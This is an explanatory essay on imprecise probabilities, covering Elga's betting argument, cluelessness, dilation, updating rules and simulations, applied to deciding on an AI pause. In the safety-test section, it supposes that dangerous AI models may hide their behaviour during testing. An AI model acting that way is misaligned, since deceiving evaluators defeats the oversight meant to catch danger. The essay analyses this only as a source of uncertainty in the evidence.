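Elga's original paper listed maximin among the rules that can permit refusing both bets, and the errata withdrew this. Maximin does refuse either bet on its own, since each has a lowest expected value below zero. But someone who knows that both bets are coming can work out in advance how they will respond to the second:

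| First choice | Lowest total if they then accept Bet B | Lowest total if they then refuse Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted Bet A | 5 | −5 |
| Refused Bet A | −7.5 | 0 |

They would accept Bet B if they had accepted Bet A, and refuse it otherwise. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain 5 and refusing it leads to a certain 0, so under maximin they accept Bet A.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that this works for any range, provided the person knows their own credences, will remember the first choice, and is certain that they will still choose rationally and hold the same opinion of H when the second bet arrives. The proof refutes Elga's claim that every promising rule for ranges fails the test. But Chandler also shows that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit refusing both bets under the same conditions. Anyone who relies on this reply therefore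 has to accept maximin's caution, and maximin can also require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler doubts Elga's main premise too. Rational people don't choose an option when another available option is certain to be better, but nobody in Elga's story chooses between "both bets" and "neither bet"; they choose whether to take Bet A, and later whether to take Bet B. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele likewise argue that Elga's principles are stronger than rationality requires, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. Anyone who weakens those principles must accept that a rational person might sometimes miss a sure gain.

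Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise credences usually can't predict their own bets. Someone with no firm opinion about whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day might buy or refuse a $1 ticket on rain at 45 cents, and the choice could depend on a passing mood. For a person who has refused Bet A, Bet B amounts to paying 40 cents for each $1 ticket on H. That price is well inside a range from 0.1 to 0.8, so they can't predict whether they will accept Bet B, and therefore can't begin the reasoning in the table.

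Mahtani thinks the proposals about plans and sequences might survive, because they can allow a person's betting to be unstable in most cases while requiring consistency within a series of bets that the person treats as one. Suppose someone accepts two bets at ten o'clock, learns that the bookmaker has lost the slips, and refuses the same bets five minutes later. This change need not be irrational, but refusing both of Elga's bets would be. Defenders of these proposals still have to answer the argument about Sally.

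Unpredictability is a more serious problem for individuals than for governments. An agency that adopted maximin as written policy could predict its later choices well enough. But it would also have to specify the exact endpoints of its probability range, and nobody has a good method for choosing them.

### Treating the range as vagueness

Roberts argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that ranges don't need a special rule. On this view, a person has one credence, but it is vague which number it is, just as it is vague exactly how tall a person must be to count as tall. The rule for choosing is still to maximise expected value by one's own credence. A statement about that credence is definitely true only if it is true for every number in the range.

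Suppose Sally refuses both bets. If her credence is below 0.4, refusing Bet A was a mistake. If it is above 0.6, refusing Bet B was a mistake. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, both refusals were mistakes. She has therefore definitely acted irrationally, although it may be indefinite which refusal was irrational. Roberts can also agree with Elga that Sally is under the same requirements in both of her situations, because in neither is it definitely true that she must accept Bet B.

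This is the neatest answer to Elga, but it departs from Levi, who held that there may be no exact credence at all. Roberts also accepts that what rationality requires is sometimes indefinite. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it gives little help to the official deciding about a pause. Doing nothing is definitely a mistake, because no probability in the range makes it the best option, but there is no definite answer about whether to support or oppose the pause.

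### One credence, with doubts about it

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges are as arbitrary as the exact numbers they replace. In an example of Elga's, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability seems justified for the next object being toothpaste. But Carr asks why the evidence should support a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001.

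A defender of ranges might say that several ranges are permissible, but then a defender of sharp credences can say the same about single numbers. The defender of ranges might instead insist on the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown, but then almost every everyday opinion would have to be that wide. A better answer is to give some probabilities more weight than others, so that the range fades out at the edges. Carr replies that these weights look just like a person's credences about which probability the evidence supports. The person might as well have one sharp credence about toothpaste and be unsure whether it is the right one.

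The philosopher James Joyce had argued for ranges using the example of a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Spreading credence evenly over every possible bias gives a probability of 17/101 that 100 tosses will produce fewer than 17 heads. That is 1/606 more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubted that anyone's evidence could make it a clear mistake to bet on the die rather than the coin. Carr agrees, but thinks a person can have a credence of exactly 17/101 and still doubt that the evidence supports it.

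People with such credences have no trouble with Elga's bets. But Carr deliberately doesn't say which credence they should have. The official's choice between supporting and opposing the pause depends on whether that credence is above or below 0.5, and on what Carr calls the most conservative view, doubts about whether the number is rational don't affect how to act on it. Carr's proposal describes the official's uncertainty well but leaves the decision just as sensitive to an arbitrary number.

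### Whether anyone has a reason to support a pause

If the ranges are wide enough, maximality may permit almost any action. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen used the rule in 2021 to question how effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, rank charitable causes. An action's indirect effects can matter far more than its direct ones, and they are so hard to foresee that perhaps neither of two options is better under every reasonable probability.

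DiGiovanni, whose case for indeterminate credences came up earlier, has developed this into a broader argument. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises about preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, which means comparing all their consequences for everyone:

1. Such a preference needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself would give the action a higher expected value.
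2. People have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that coarse, partly because many possible consequences have not occurred to them.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other, and therefore no such justification for supporting or opposing an AI pause. The range from 0.45 to 0.65 used above is DiGiovanni's example for the pause question. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people's choices.

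DiGiovanni also gives an example about research on controlling AI systems. In one version, the research lowers the chance that a misaligned AI shapes the long-run future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point. The net effect is +0.0058 if the future under those humans is worth 2 on DiGiovanni's scale, and −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. DiGiovanni considers both values reasonable and sees no principled way to divide weight between them.

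DiGiovanni argues that people who say exact estimates lead to better decisions, as Ryan Greenblatt did about *AI 2027*, judge "better" by a standard that already assumes exact probabilities. This argument overlooks that, for ordinary decisions, anyone can compare how well different methods have done. It is much stronger for an AI catastrophe, where there are no past results to compare. DiGiovanni answers arguments that resemble Elga's by rejecting the principle behind the Sally case, that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead.

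An essay competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 entries in August 2026, and Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Thornley's main argument generalises the official's coin toss. Under standard assumptions, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some random mixture of other options beats it under all of them. People therefore have a justified preference for that mixture, so DiGiovanni's conclusion is false as stated. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one probability in the set and avoiding any that is best under none.

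Thornley looks for options that are not best under any probability in the range by comparing each option with slight variants, such as giving a charity a cent more or less. This test is unreliable, because an option that only ties with its variants could still be joint best. Even if the test worked, it would not settle whether to support or oppose the pause. The coin toss rules out doing nothing, but support and opposition are each uniquely best under some probability in the range, so Thornley's rule permits both.

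One judge made a similar point when explaining why the essay had not changed their mind. Continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best option under one probability distribution but terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. The judge thought that being the best option under at least one distribution was too weak a reason to override other moral views.

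Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, criticized maximality. If an action's expected value ranges from just below zero to a million, maximality gives no preference for it over doing nothing, yet a tiny piece of evidence that raises the bottom of the range above zero creates a full preference. Vinding proposes that preferences come in degrees. One suggested measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the pause, the midpoints are 0.1 and −0.1 and each half-width is 0.2, so the official would prefer support to opposition to degree 0.5.

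This avoids the jump, but it can reverse a preference for no good reason. Suppose that under four probability distributions option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The measure favours A to degree 0.5. Now add to both options the same background events, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1. The difference between the options is unchanged under every distribution, but the measure now favours B to degree 0.5. Vinding thinks such a reversal may be defensible. A judge called such reversals a serious flaw in a measure of which action is better, and doubted that anyone could define the ranges precisely enough to calculate a degree.

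*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, another response to DiGiovanni, compares the options' worst cases and still finds a tie on whether to pause. The official avoided a tie under maximin only because the range was lopsided and doing nothing had little downside.

The three judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, and *Results* reports that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. Since one of them wrote the argument and another had published a forerunner of it, their verdict is weak evidence of whether the critics failed. Their specific objections are better evidence, because neither prize-winning proposal gives the official a reason, independent of any contestable rule, to choose a side.

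## Learning from new evidence when the probabilities are a range

An official who can't choose between supporting and opposing a pause might reasonably want more evidence first. Someone with a sharp credence would update by Bayes' rule, dividing the probability that the claim and the evidence are both true by the probability of the evidence. The usual extension to ranges is the generalised Bayes rule, which applies Bayes' rule to every member of the credal set and keeps all the resulting probabilities. Updating this way often narrows the range, but it can also leave the range unchanged, or widen it whichever way the evidence turns out.

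### The painted coin

The philosopher Roger White published the best-known example in 2010. A friend has a fair coin and knows whether some claim X is true, while the player knows nothing about X. The friend paints over the coin's markings, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The coin lands with "X" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

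Each member of the player's credal set gives X some probability x. "X" lands face up if X is true and the coin lands heads, with probability x/2, or if X is false and the coin lands tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so after seeing "X", that member gives heads a probability of (x/2)/(1/2), which is x. The player's set contains every value of x from 0 to 1, so the probability of heads, which was exactly 1/2, now ranges from 0 to 1. If "not X" had landed face up, each member would have given heads a probability of 1 − x, and the range would again be 0 to 1. Statisticians call it dilation when the range widens whichever result an observation gives.

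### A safety test that widens the range

A safety test for AI models can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is dangerous with probability 0.2 and that safe models pass the test 90% of the time. Dangerous models may hide their behaviour during testing, so their pass rate q could be anything from 10% to 100%. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous, given a pass) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.72)

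P(dangerous, given a fail) = 0.2(1 − q) / (0.2(1 − q) + 0.08)

Across all values of q, the probability ranges from 0.027 to 0.217 after a pass and from 0 to 0.692 after a fail. Both ranges contain the original 0.2, so the official ends up with a wider range either way.

This happens because nobody knows whether a pass or a fail is the bad result. If q is below 0.9, dangerous models pass less often than safe ones, so a pass is reassuring. If q is above 0.9, they pass more often, so a pass is a warning. If q is exactly 0.9, the result is irrelevant. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved that dilation under the generalised Bayes rule can occur only if the set of probability distributions includes one like this last case, in which the claim and the evidence are independent.

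Their theorem also suggests a remedy. If the evaluators could establish that dangerous models pass at most 80% of the time, the probability that the model is dangerous would be 0.027 to 0.182 after a pass and 0.333 to 0.692 after a fail. Every probability in the set would then fall after a pass and rise after a fail. For this test, establishing a modest limit on how often dangerous models pass would be more useful than observing any number of further passes without one.

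### Dempster's conditioning and sure loss

Belief functions have their own updating method, Dempster's conditioning, which is a special case of Dempster's rule for combining experts. The analyst combines the existing belief function with one that assigns all its mass to the new fact. In the test, the masses are 0.72 for a safe model that passes, 0.08 for a safe model that fails, 0.02 for a dangerous model that passes, and 0.18 for a dangerous model whose result is undetermined. Dempster's conditioning counts the whole 0.18 as dangerous models that pass if the result is a pass, and as dangerous models that fail if the result is a fail. A third method, the geometric rule, discards the 0.18 in both cases.

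| Rule | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes rule | 0.027 to 0.217 | 0 to 0.692 |
| Dempster's conditioning | 0.217 | 0.692 |
| Geometric rule | 0.027 | 0 |

Dempster's conditioning gives exact answers, but both are above 0.2, so belief in danger rises whatever the test result. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows how a bettor could exploit this. Before the test, the official would accept 20.5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the model is dangerous, since the ticket seems to be worth 20 cents. After either result, the official would buy it back for 21.5 cents, since it now seems to be worth at least 21.7. The official loses a cent either way, which theorists call a sure loss. Under the geometric rule, belief in danger falls after either result, and the opposite trades produce the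 loss.

The mistake is to combine two assumptions that cannot both be true. Dempster's answer after a pass is correct if q is 1, and its answer after a fail is correct if q is 0.1. Gong and Meng find the same mistake in the three prisoners puzzle, in which one prisoner, chosen at random, will be spared. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard answers truthfully, but nobody knows which name the guard would favour if both B and C were to die. Whichever name the guard gives, A's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under Dempster's conditioning, falls to 0 under the geometric rule, and dilates to a range from 0 to 1/2 under the generalised Bayes rule.

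They also prove that the generalised Bayes rule can never cause a sure loss, and that its ranges are always at least as wide as those of the other two rules. In their view, which fault is worse depends on what the range is for. If it is an estimate of some true probability, dilation defeats the purpose of collecting evidence. If it is a pair of betting prices, a sure loss is unacceptable, whereas a wider range only keeps a person out of some bets. Abstaining is less safe for a regulator, because declining to decide about an AI model still has consequences.

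### Turning down a free test

Suppose deploying the model is worth +1 if it is safe and −3 if it is dangerous, and not deploying is worth 0. Without the test, deployment has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so an official who follows maximin would deploy.

With the test, the same official would deploy after a pass, since the lowest expected value is then 1 − 4 × 0.217 = 0.13. They would not deploy after a fail, since that value is then 1 − 4 × 0.692 = −1.77. Before the test, the expected value of following this plan is 0.72 − 0.6q, which is only 0.12 if q is 1. The official therefore prefers to decide without the test, and would give up as much as 0.08 in expected value to avoid seeing a free result.

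This cannot happen with sharp credences. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value. Good's theorem applies to each member of the official's credal set separately, and each gives the test a value between 0 and 0.46. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains the conflict by treating the set as a committee. Each member welcomes the evidence on the assumption that they will make the later decision themselves, but the whole committee will make it. In the AI test, the member with q = 1 thinks that only safe models fail and would deploy after a fail too, but knows that the committee won't.

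Bradley and Steele show that maximality is less extreme than maximin. It can permit a person to avoid free evidence, and even to pay to avoid it, but it always permits learning too. They think no plausible rule for ranges does better, and conclude that a rational rule may permit avoiding evidence but must not require it. This makes the choice of rule harder, because maximin, which avoids the problem that Elga's two bets raise for ranges, can require an official to refuse a safety test.

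The official could avoid this problem by committing to a plan in advance. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of evidence for someone who compares complete plans before seeing any results. These include plans that ignore the evidence, so access to evidence can't make the best plan worse. Here the best plan under maximin is to deploy whatever the result. That plan is worth 0.2, so the value of the test is zero instead of negative. But the official would have to deploy the model even if it failed the safety test, and it is hard to imagine a government keeping to that commitment.

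Ignoring evidence can nevertheless be the better policy. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes someone who knows the exact probability of an event and then observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown. Whatever they observe, their probability for the event widens to the range 0 to 1, and the best worst-case policy is to guess at random. If the event had a probability of 0.95, they would go from being right 95% of the time to half the time. For the AI test, better information about q would remove the problem with less loss than ignoring the test. If q were known to be at most 0.8, using the test would be worth at least 0.24, and even a maximin official would accept it.

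### White's objection from reflection

White thought dilation showed that ranges are irrational. According to the reflection principle, a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to have later. The player with the painted coin knows in advance that the range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so by reflection it should already be 0 to 1, which is absurd for a fair coin.

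One reply is that every member of the set satisfies the principle. For a member that gives X a probability of 0.9, the updated probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 1/2. The two updated sets also differ, despite having the same range, because the member that moves to 0.9 after "X" moves to 0.1 after "not X". The player therefore has no single future opinion to adopt in advance. James Joyce and others conclude that a person's state of belief is the whole credal set, not the range.

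Another reply, from Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler, tries to dispel the impression that the side showing is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. That impression is mistaken for the painted coin, because the side is irrelevant only to someone whose probability for X is exactly 1/2. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argue that the player is really learning "heads if and only if X", and that updating on such statements feels strange even with sharp credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether their account explains every case of dilation. It doesn't seem to explain the AI test, where the trouble comes from an unknown pass rate.

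*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) replaces reflection with a different kind of deference to one's better-informed self, and proves that people with suitable credal sets defer in this way. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further levels of confidence about the members of the set, so that the first-level confidences implied by the top level effectively don't dilate. This solution relies partly on a conjecture and moves some way back towards Carr's single credence with doubts about that credence.

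These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but they don't help the maximin official, whose choices depend only on the lowest expected values. Dilation also weakens one of the reasons for reporting ranges, because the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence lies behind it. The official knows more after the test than before, but someone comparing "0.2" with "0 to 0.692" would think the opposite.

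### Ranges that never narrow

Someone with no opinion about a claim might start with every probability from 0 to 1. Suppose they then learn something ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A starting probability of 0.5 falls to 0.09, but 0.99 falls only to 0.91, and 0.999 to 0.99. However strong the evidence, every value between 0 and 1 is still reached from some starting probability, so the range stays at 0 to 1 unless the evidence settles the claim outright. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

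A milder form of this effect occurs with ranges that are not completely open. If the sceptics, at 0.001, and the concerned group, at 0.25, agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely when an AI catastrophe is coming, they move to 0.01 and 0.77. If they agree that it is ten times as likely when no catastrophe is coming, they move to 0.0001 and 0.03. The gap between the probabilities grows in the first case and shrinks in the second, but the concerned group's odds remain 333 times the sceptics' odds, and evidence that both groups interpret the same way cannot reduce that ratio.

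Dempster's conditioning can avoid inertia. In an example that Gong and Meng discuss, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and nobody knows anything about their chances. A witness then reports that the boxer won if and only if a fair coin landed heads. The generalised Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance at 0 to 1, while Dempster's conditioning makes it exactly 1/2. An answer of 1/2 is sensible if the coin somehow decided the fight, but not if the witness just happened to see two matching results. None of the three rules can both allow learning from complete ignorance and always avoid a sure loss.

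Walley accepted inertia as the natural result of a trivial starting point and recommended starting close to complete ignorance instead. His imprecise Dirichlet model does this for repeated trials. Each member of the set behaves as if it had already seen s imaginary trials, and the members differ only in how many of these they count as events. After n events in N real trials, the probability of an event in the next trial has these bounds:

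- lower probability = n / (N + s)
- upper probability = (n + s) / (N + s)

Before any trials, the range is still 0 to 1, but evidence can shift every distribution in the set. With s = 2, ten trials without an event give a range from 0 to 2/12, or about 0.167. The data don't determine s, so the analyst has to choose it by judgement. A larger s makes the range narrow more slowly.

### What would count as a trial

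To use this model for AI catastrophe, an analyst has to decide what counts as a trial. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without a catastrophe. If each year is a trial and s is 2, the upper probability for the next year is 2/6, or 0.33. Counting model releases instead of years does not lower this figure, because dividing the same record into smaller pieces adds no real information about the coming year. If there were 100 releases in those four years and 25 more are due in the next year, the upper probability of a catastrophe from at least one of the 25 is 0.36.

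The starting date matters far more. If the record begins with the 1956 workshop that launched the field of AI, there are 70 trials and the upper probability falls to 2/72, or 0.028. But most of those years provide almost no evidence about today's systems. The model also treats trials as interchangeable, while developers intend each generation of AI to do things that earlier ones could not. The formula therefore still cannot solve the problem of choosing a reference class.

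### Simulated learners

Long-run guarantees are of little use for AI catastrophe, so it matters how well people who use probability ranges decide while they are still learning. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulate betting games in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. Each test used the same coin for 1,000 games of five tosses. In each game, a player watched four tosses and could then bet on the fifth at a randomly chosen price or abstain. Players carried all their observations over to later games. The coin's chance of landing heads was 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1.

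One player had a sharp credence and began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The others began with sets of starting opinions and used nine decision rules between them. The sharp player made more money on average, especially when the coin was strongly biased. Some of the others equalled it on the remaining coins, but none did better. The sharp player was also the best at avoiding overall losses, although caution is supposed to be the strength of using ranges.

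The players with ranges did worse because their opinions changed more slowly, as the imprecise Dirichlet model illustrates. After four heads in four tosses, the sharp player's probability of another head is 5/6. With s = 2 the range is 0.67 to 1. With s = 10 it is 0.29 to 1, so a cautious player would still refuse an even-money bet on heads. In a follow-up study, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), some players used Dempster's updating with the same initial ranges and decision rules. Dempster's updating always produces ranges at least as narrow as the generalised Bayes rule does, but this did not remove the disadvantage.

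The coins suited the sharp player well because their biases were spread evenly around 1/2, much as it had assumed at the start. Every player also had thousands of relevant observations. The studies are good evidence against using very wide ranges for repeated decisions with quick feedback, such as flagging suspicious requests to an AI system, but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that nobody can observe more than once.

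Another simulation, from *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, July 2026), has players who can learn about a project only by choosing it. dan.pandori entered the essay in the competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's cluelessness argument. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results. In the first experiment, players spent 500 steps choosing among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0.

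Over 300 runs, a player with sharp credences earned about 661 on average. A player with ranges who picked at random among the options that maximality permitted earned about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. This player's permitted options fell from eleven to fewer than two by step 100. A third player had the same ranges but took the safe option unless a project's lowest expected value was above 0. It never chose a project, so it earned nothing. This follows from the set-up, since every range began partly below 0 and only trying projects could change the ranges, but it shows how caution can prevent learning.

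The second experiment removed the feedback. In 200,000 single decisions with evenly balanced evidence, acting on an exact best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay therefore concedes DiGiovanni's point about isolated decisions whose consequences nobody will observe.

In the third, a player could stay in a familiar area worth 1 per step or try an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar area was worth 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise caused a single loss of 50, after which the player could return. Trying it is better if p is above 0.34 with 100 steps, or above 0.09 with 500. Someone whose range for p is 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore when there are 500 steps, because the whole range is above 0.09.

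DiGiovanni replied that the argument had never recommended inaction, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. The number of steps is also unknown. If it could be anything from 100 to 500, the same range for p no longer gives a definite answer. For AI catastrophe, the assumption that the player can return is an even greater problem. If a bad result ended the game and the player lost all the remaining value, exploring would be better only if p were above about 0.5, regardless of the game's potential length.
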